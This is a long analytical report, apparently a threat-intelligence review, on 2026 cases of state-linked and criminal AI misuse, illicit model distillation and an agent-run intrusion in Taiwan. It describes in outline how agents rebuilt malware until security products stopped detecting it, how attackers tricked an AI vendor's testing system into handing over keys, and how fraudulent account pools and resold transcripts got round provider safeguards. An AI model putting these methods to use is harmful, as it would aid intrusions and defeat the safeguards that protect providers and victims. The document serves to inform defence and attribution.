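In September 2026 Anthropic gave more detail on a smaller number of operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presented them as its most notable cases, not as typical ones. Three of them show how much the strength of a state link can vary.

The evidence of state involvement is strongest for GTG-20006. One operator was a Russian speaker using the name JackPoterz, and the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic linked the group to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. If that match is right, this was a state-run operation. But Anthropic gave no level of confidence, and the report's introduction refers only to "suspected state-sponsored groups".

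Most of the targets were connected to the war in Ukraine. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies and targeted two former senior officials through their WhatsApp accounts. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college. A few targets had no obvious connection to Ukraine, including a technology authority in North Africa from which the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

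The group also prioritized drones, copying the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stealing the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the product was designed and who supplied the components. Anthropic thought the group was particularly interested in software for drone control and AI vision. The evidence of a state link is stronger for this theft of AI-related technology than in the cases of Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan, although what the group took would help to build a weapon, not a frontier model.

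Much of the operation ran on automated workflows. AI agents registered internet domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for security products that recognised the group's malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People mainly refined the workflows. Replacing a detected tool used to take skilled labour. If agents can do that work, detecting a tool hinders the attacker much less than the Pyramid of Pain implies. Anthropic says that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

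The group's habits were harder to replace. To reach travelling officials and drone makers, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and diverted guests' traffic to its own servers. Microsoft had described the same method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in a July 2026 report. The overlap gives this case much better support than GTG-1002 has, but it does not independently prove who gave the orders, because another group could copy the method.

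### GTG-10007: students, contractors or something else

The operators of GTG-10007 spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing with another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for software flaws to the two undergraduates, but Anthropic also refers to other operators.

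They were ambitious for a group of this kind. They targeted about 50 organisations and ran a research programme in which agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, wrote attack code and tested it on copies in a laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but Anthropic says only that the operators confirmed several flaws in one security product. RAND had thought a lone professional unlikely to find even a single zero-day, so a few confirmed flaws would be a good result for students.

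Several facts suggest that the group had a state customer. It mapped the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including military doctrine and US government contract notices. Another program summarised this material in the style of an intelligence report and sent the summaries to a distribution portal, which suggests that the group expected people to read them.

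Other facts do not fit a state operation well. Anthropic says the operators aimed all their hands-on intrusions at victims in China, where they broke into company systems. A foreign intelligence unit would have little reason to do this, and the Chinese authorities would have some reason to stop it. The account is not quite consistent, because Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Automated workflows may have done that with little human involvement, but Anthropic does not explain it.

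Nothing published shows that a state ran, paid or directed the group, or that officials knew about it and let it continue. The operators may have been working for a contractor, building up a stock of flaws to sell, or practising for the jobs they wanted. In the last two cases, as in Ding's, nobody would have ordered the work. A company whose equipment the students were studying has the same flaws to fix whether or not a state was behind the work, but counting GTG-10007 as a confirmed Chinese state operation would be wrong.

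### GTG-50020: criminals looking for an unreleased model

GTG-50020 was a financially motivated, Russian-speaking group. It had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and it sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data taken from one of them. It then turned to the AI industry and tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its credentials, including keys for several developers' models. The group used the stolen keys to run further attacks and tried the same method on about 30 AI companies in four days.

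The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says the group never entered the company's own systems and that every stolen key belonged to a customer.

The case matters for threat models because the group was trying to use a model rather than copy its weights. A developer that has secured its weights must still give outside testers and partners some access to new models, and those outsiders may have much weaker security than the developer. The case is also relevant to state threats, although no state was involved. Russian intelligence has used passwords stolen with a criminal tool, and a government could similarly buy access to a model from a group like this one.

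### What Google saw during the year

Google sees AI misuse both in requests to its Gemini models and in the break-ins its Mandiant unit investigates. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. It reports that groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using AI for research, deceptive emails and code, but that none had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". State groups had started to experiment with agents, but three months after Anthropic announced GTG-1002, Google had not yet seen evidence of agents being used in real attacks.

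That had changed by May. The year's second *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools recorded information about the target and chose the next step with little supervision. Google also found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attackers were criminals, and Google may have stopped them before they used it.

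Progress was uneven after that. According to CyberInsider's report on Google's September findings, one China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design an agent that would study a target and decide how to proceed, but the group never got past trying to build it. Google also found that criminals took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials.

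In November Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system analyzed newly published software fixes to find the flaws they repaired, then attacked machines whose owners had not yet installed them. Google named neither a group nor a state. Google also described a China-linked group that was building an automated framework, probably for espionage. The most autonomous operations Google reported in 2026 were therefore not those with the strongest evidence of state involvement.

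### Where the companies agree

Anthropic and Google both found that most malicious users want help with ordinary tasks such as research, writing code and fixing errors. In both companies' cases, AI mainly made familiar methods faster and cheaper. Both also reported that users were moving from asking for advice to letting agents act, although Anthropic saw this several months earlier. Working from the victims' side, TrendAI (2026) similarly reported that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. This is useful support because TrendAI does not depend on a model provider's logs.

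OpenAI's published cases in 2026 were largely about propaganda. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that attackers usually combine AI with conventional tools and sometimes use several models, as one Chinese operator did. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described probably Chinese accounts that produced social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposedly Israeli think tank that had Russian operators and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have had a small audience.

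Another Russian operation used a fake research centre to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's output was original work by local staff, who apparently did not know who they were working for. ChatGPT helped the operators forge supposedly leaked documents, but people did most of the research that made the centre look genuine. Google likewise found that AI had saved propagandists time without producing a breakthrough.

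Where the companies' reports agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the companies worked independently, because they share indicators and read one another's reports. An investigator who has just read about agent frameworks is more likely to look for them. The reports also leave out anyone who runs their own model. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a China-linked group that attacked US medical facilities, ran its own model in cloud systems it had broken into.

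### What the cases suggest about four states

Knowing how states differ helps defenders judge what each one is likely to want. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* examines why groups aligned with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran adopt AI in different ways, starting from each country's circumstances. (APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's term for a skilled and patient group, usually one linked to a state.) Defenders can compare its analysis with the providers' cases.

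China-linked groups appear in the widest variety of cases. In Google's reports, they profiled people in Pakistan, looked for flaws in routers, tested ways into US targets and wrote software to manage a network that hides where an attack comes from. The *2025 APT Report* from Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent company, describes China's AI industry as self-sustaining and able to compete at scale despite sanctions. China-linked groups still worked to get access to American models. One tried a script that opens paid accounts and cancels them at once, and another pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

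The effort suggests that bans cause these groups at least some trouble and that the groups find the American models worth it. It does not show that Chinese hackers in general prefer American models, because those satisfied with Chinese models rarely appear in American companies' records. Several of the same 2026 reports also contain accusations that companies, many of them Chinese, used such accounts for illicit distillation.

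Russia's needs are more immediate. Trend Micro reports that the country is applying AI to war and surveillance despite a shortage of hardware, and TrendAI expected it to tighten control of information before the September 2026 parliamentary elections. GTG-20006's interest in drones fits the military aim. The surveillance aim may explain a case that Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, in which a Russia-based group was experimenting with AI to search Telegram channels for material of interest to the authorities. Google also found Russia-linked malware in Ukraine padded with harmless code written by a model. One program checked the daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like routine administration. This evidence suggests that Russian services are currently more likely to misuse an AI company's models, or to steal from firms that make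 military AI, than to spend years pursuing frontier weights. That inference rests on a small number of cases, and the end of the war could change it.

TrendAI describes North Korea as a nuclear-armed state that funds itself partly through cyber theft, and Trend Micro links its use of AI to the cost of its missile programme. Google saw one North Korean group look up technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies so that its members could pose as recruiters. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test attack code. Google thought that a collection of attack code this large would be impractical to manage without AI, which suggests that a shortage of skilled staff had previously limited the group.

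In the Iranian cases, operators were mostly trying to win someone's trust. APT42, a government-backed group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target was likely to answer. It also used the model to translate and to develop malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian operation that planted articles under the names of invented journalists. Gaps in language and cultural knowledge seem to constrain these operators, and a language model eases both with little effort. TrendAI reports that Iran-aligned activity rises with regional tension, so activity in a quiet period is a poor guide to activity in the next crisis.

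### How the findings changed safeguards

Anthropic used the study of the 832 accounts to adjust its classifiers and probes (detectors that look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity), which now give more weight to the techniques associated with high ARiES scores. It has also continued to develop ways to recognise long sequences of autonomous steps. On its most capable models, new safeguards immediately block some requests, such as those for ransomware or the mass removal of data. Requests that could help either an attacker or a defender go through a verification programme so that security professionals can continue their work.

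Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the attackers. It also used the attackers' requests to improve its classifiers and Gemini, so that the model would refuse similar requests. Gemini had already refused some requests from UNC795, a China-based group that used it several days a week. Google also recommends that providers study the network traffic of services that pool many accounts, because banning accounts one at a time is ineffective when a script can open more.

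The reports give little evidence of how well these changes work. Anthropic improved its classifiers after GTG-1002, yet agents ran large parts of the operations it found from December 2025 onwards. The better classifiers may have helped it catch those operations sooner, but it has not published figures that would show this. None of its September cyber cases involved the newer Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, although attackers had also had less time and opportunity to try those models.

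## 2026: copying models through purchased access

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy much of what a rival's model does without stealing its weights. It is usually legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It is illicit when done covertly, at scale and without the owner's permission. RAND's experts gave the method low scores in 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation, and three US security agencies had made similar accusations.

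A single request in such a campaign may look like any other customer's, so to recognise the campaign, a provider has to work out that thousands of accounts serve one hidden buyer. This is much like sorting intrusions into clusters. It is harder to judge whether a government is behind the buyer and how much the copying improved the buyer's models.

### The February disclosures

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide to copy Gemini. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google recognised it in real time. Google did not name any of the companies.

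That month, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

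Google and Anthropic both blamed companies rather than intelligence services, but only Google described the problem as worldwide. Anthropic's sales policy may explain some of the difference. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese buyer has to use a false identity, which Anthropic looks for in its fraud checks. A European competitor could open an account in its own name, break the same rule against training on Claude's answers, and attract much less attention.

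### Transfer stations, pooled accounts and resold transcripts

A grey market of proxy services, known as transfer stations, sells model access to buyers Anthropic turns away. A station passes each customer's request to the model through one of its own accounts and returns the answer, so the provider sees the station's account and not the customer. According to Anthropic, stations open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and some use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which hackers also use as cover. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

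Pooling accounts also saves money. The US agencies found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

A station can keep a copy of everything that passes through it and sell the transcripts. SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' exchanges. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account with the provider, so it leaves no trace there. MiniMax used a shell company to run its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect training data. This is plausible because an AI developer would normally want to sell its own models too, but reselling American models may be profitable by itself.

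Moonshot and DeepSeek used their own customers as a source of realistic questions. They secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Several of the campaigns also tried to extract the model's intermediate reasoning, which providers usually hide and which is better training material than the final answer alone.

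### Tracing accounts to one company

Analysts begin by looking at how accounts behave. If hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, all exercising the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data. A single such prompt would not suggest this. The accounts may also be coordinated, as in DeepSeek's February campaign, where they shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

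This produces a cluster but does not identify the buyer. To do that, Anthropic compared network addresses, infrastructure and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans. A link to a named employee is strong evidence, as was the photo album that led CrowdStrike to a Chinese army building. A match with a product plan is weak evidence unless something else supports it, because several companies may be training similar models at once.

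When customers share a station, analysts can attribute traffic to the wrong one. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst who assigned a whole pool of accounts to its biggest customer would overstate that customer's share. Bans can help analysts connect pools, because a sudden move of traffic from one pool to another is a reason to link them. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second.

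Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it has published too little of the underlying data for outsiders to check them. Some independent evidence comes from the models' writing style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the developer behind each text. The three best judges attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of those judges had correctly attributed 93 and 77 per cent of the texts by the two previous Kimi models to Moonshot. Kimi's style therefore changed between April and July 2026, a period that overlaps with the May-to-July campaign Anthropic reported.

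The judges often guess Anthropic or OpenAI when they do not recognise a model, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of distillation. But they also noticed specific habits of Claude's, such as dry wit, far more often in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 than in earlier versions, and a separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift. The evidence on Alibaba is less consistent. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, yet the best judge correctly identified 89 per cent of the texts by one Qwen3.6 model as Alibaba's, and the judges attributed most texts by the later Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Similarities in style can support an accusation of distillation, but a model may learn coding from Claude without learning to write like it, or may pick up Claude's style from text that other people have published.

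In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) propose a more direct test. They train one set of comparison models on the suspected teacher's reasoning and another set without it, then measure how well each set predicts the teacher's output and which set the suspect model more closely matches. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, meaning it should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty. Chen and Du used small models, and building comparison models on the scale of Kimi K3 would be extremely expensive.

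### The volumes reported in September

Anthropic published its second account on 10 September, two days after the US agencies' advisory (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The account gave totals for five companies. The last column divides each total by the number of days it covers, counting May to July as 92 days.

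| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Neither figure is a reliable way to rank the campaigns. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the periods, and two weeks at the height of a campaign will give a higher average than three months that include quiet weeks. Zhipu also used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were partly serving customers. A single exchange may be a long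 programming session or a request to grade one answer.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its activity, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and the February report does not mention the forwarding of customers' requests.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, researchers at Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, built hacking puzzles from public records of software flaws and tried to train on frontier models' solutions. They began with Anthropic's Fable model, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results and they eventually gave up on it. They then switched to another US developer's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says they chose these two models expressly because they thought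 the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards did protect it, but Zhipu could still look for similar skills in other models, so a developer that protects its newest model also has to consider what can be copied from its older models and from its competitors' models.

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them at once, and it can require users to prove their identity. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that training on those answers is less useful. Google already uses defences that can do this. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without warning. According to CyberInsider, the advisory also describes quality checks that distillers use to detect altered answers.

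### The April memo and the September advisory

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, signed a White House memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* notes, but warned that their makers could sell them cheaply and remove their safeguards. In the memo, the administration promised to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposed no sanctions, as The Next Web pointed out.

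Other parts of the government went further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, advanced by a House committee the day before, that would publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A State Department cable then asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so the cable may not be evidence of a separate investigation.

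On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the American models each company allegedly used, so readers can check the accusations against release dates.

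The DeepSeek entry fails that check. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Both came out after the period the agencies gave, and too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1.

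Later versions may explain part of this. DeepSeek released a series of updates under the V3 name, and Desai and colleagues date V3.2 to 1 December 2025, late enough to have used both American models. But later versions don't explain the stated period, or the entry's inclusion of R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025. The agencies probably combined evidence from different dates in one entry. They also left out o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was selling while DeepSeek developed R1. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI complained at the time that DeepSeek had taken its reasoning.

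The Moonshot entry has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot had no need to obtain its outputs covertly. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left little time for such training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's own report does not support the agencies' claim either, since it says Moonshot mostly used Opus models and mentions Fable only in Zhipu's case.

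The agencies may have seen traffic that Anthropic did not, and mistakes in the list do not show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic and OpenAI based their accusations on their own records. But the DeepSeek entry does not support the claim that R1, the model that made the company famous, came from the American models listed in that entry.

### From a company to a state

On the state's role, the agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and, later, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The agencies don't explain in either passage which officials knew, when those officials found out or what the assessment is based on.

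Saying that the state knew of the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying it paid for or directed them. At most, awareness would show that the state tolerated them. Any Chinese official who read the news after Anthropic's announcement of 23 February knew of the accusations. Awareness of the campaigns from May to July is therefore easy to believe and of little use to a defender. Awareness in 2024 would mean more, but the advisory gives no date for when it began.

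The Chinese government's public position makes tolerance of the campaigns more likely. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 9 September the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A government with that view has little reason to stop those companies. But the ministry also called the accusations groundless, so it did not admit to knowing about the campaigns.

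Some evidence counts against state direction. Anthropic found that the requests Moonshot passed to Claude included surveillance data on one person in Chengdu, drawn from a network of hundreds of cameras, some of them outside Chinese military facilities. Anthropic thought the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and others that exposed live log-ins for a Russian government database. A Chinese security service in charge of these campaigns would be very unlikely to let an American company receive such material. This suggests that the companies were making their own decisions, but it does not rule out a state role, because officials could have approved of distillation without knowing about the forwarding.

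They also had sufficient commercial reasons. Google saw private companies in many countries trying the same thing, and a developer short of chips gains from cheaper training data with or without government involvement. On the published evidence, these companies are acting for profit, and their government probably tolerates it.

### From volume to benefit

The agencies argue that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. Scale is a poor guide to how much distillation contributed, because it measures how much text a company collected. The benefit depends on how much of that text the company used, at what stage of training, and what it could have done without the text.

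Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, made one of the few independent estimates of how much data was collected. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens by February. The examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable, so the quantity was large enough to improve a model meaningfully. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and doubted that distillation was a crucial factor for any of the three companies.

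At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, so Alibaba must have discarded most of its exchanges or used them for something else. Anthropic, which has more reason than Lambert to stress the harm, reports from its own research that fewer exchanges than these companies harvested can bring significant gains. If a small set is enough, tens of millions more exchanges add little, and a provider that blocks 90 per cent of a campaign may not have prevented much of the benefit.

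The usefulness of another model's answers depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples, which another model can supply. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself and learns from the attempts that succeed, so another model's answers are of little use. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that imitation is known to degrade badly over long tasks, the kind developers now most want their agents to do.

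*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect "oversold". It points out that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without examples to start from, which worked but was less efficient. The essay argues that distillation saves effort at the beginning, and that the hard part is building varied practice tasks, called environments, that a model cannot cheat on. The technical argument from Zyphra and Lambert is a good one, but both have an interest in keeping distillation respectable, since Zyphra distils other companies' models and Lambert's work on Olmo also relied on text generated by other models.

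Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its reinforcement-learning environments, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and judge its models' answers. This is closer to using Claude as an unauthorised engineer than to distillation, and a count of exchanges would barely show it. If environments are the bottleneck, this help may have been more useful than millions of copied answers.

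Experiments confirm that copying can work, but the gains vary. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, with about three billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on a test of school arithmetic problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when it trained only on questions and final answers. On a harder mathematics test, training on worked solutions raised its score to between 12 and 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for questions and answers alone. Because the model was small and very weak to begin with, the results provide little evidence of how much a developer with a strong model of its own would gain.

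DeepSeek has said that its V4 model trails the best models by about three to six months, according to Lawfare. A company that copied each new American model would lag by roughly that much, but so might an independent competitor with fewer chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent developers than for large technology firms, which have their own data. There is no reliable independent estimate of how much time or money copying saves. The evidence suggests that copying is a useful shortcut, probably most valuable when a company enters a field where its own models are weak, but does not show that it is the "critical core" the agencies describe.

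### Replies, and whether this is theft

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In October, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* noted that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons not to comment.

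The Chinese government responded on their behalf. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards, since American companies also distil models and some have disclosed training on Chinese ones. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had already interpreted the April memo as a new form of technology control that reflected American unease about China's open models.

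The charge of double standards is partly right. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, as Desai and colleagues note. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that this was legal because Moonshot had released Kimi openly, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models. As reported by Xinhua, the ministry's statement did not mention the false identities or stolen cards.

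Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with abuse of access, and that this confusion is now driving legislation that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models. US academics and small developers had worried for years about breaking the same terms of service, but no provider took action against them. Google, by contrast, says that copying a model this way is effectively intellectual property theft. Others are concerned that the claims go beyond the evidence. Qian, a scholar quoted by the security industry association ASIS International, said such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

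Stealing a payment card or an access key is theft from its owner. Buying answers and training on them against the seller's terms is a breach of contract, and the disclosures don't settle whether it is also legally theft of intellectual property. The two need different defences, because identity and payment checks can catch fraud but not a customer who signs up honestly, pays and then trains a model on the answers.

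## Summer 2026: AI-run attacks and the limits of attribution

Anthropic and OpenAI could accuse companies of illicit distillation because the requests had passed through the two labs' systems. An attacker who only wants to break into a network can avoid those systems by downloading a model and running it privately. In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on an Asian government by AI agents built from public models and software. Dream had found 1,395 of the attacker's working files and could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but could not name a state behind the attack.

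### The intrusion in Taiwan

The attack ran from 1 to 4 July, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, counts 12 waves, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets and methods. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They needed no zero-days because the systems had familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords and developer tools that outsiders could reach.

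When one route failed, the agents searched published security research for others and moved to whichever looked most promising. They also checked one another's findings. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents threw out seven false leads, including one that was only an email server timing out. In GTG-1002, the 2025 campaign that used Claude, people had to catch the model's mistakes.

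Accounts differ on how far the attack reached. Lagonsin writes that it "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as writing that the attacker was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, which means looking for a way in rather than breaking in. They also differ on how much of the work people did. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack fully autonomous, while Dream called it "near-autonomous" and stressed how much careful adjustment such a system needs before it works.

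Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. On 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry among the targets. The digital ministry said its own monitoring units had noticed the activity in July and that the attackers had combined agents with conventional hacking. The case therefore has corroboration from the victim, which GTG-1002 still lacks.

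The evidence about the attacker is much thinner. The agents' internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and their analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Dream concluded only that the operator worked in Chinese. CyberScoop's article nevertheless begins with "suspected Chinese hackers", and Paganini (2026) is headlined *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. The language is weaker evidence than either description implies, since people in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified Chinese. The targets would certainly interest Chinese intelligence, but China is also the expected suspect in an attack on Taiwan, which makes it easy to accept weak evidence.

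### TeamT5 and the QTFY seizure

Later that month, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that groups it already considered affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups used DeepSeek and other open-source models. The researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*.

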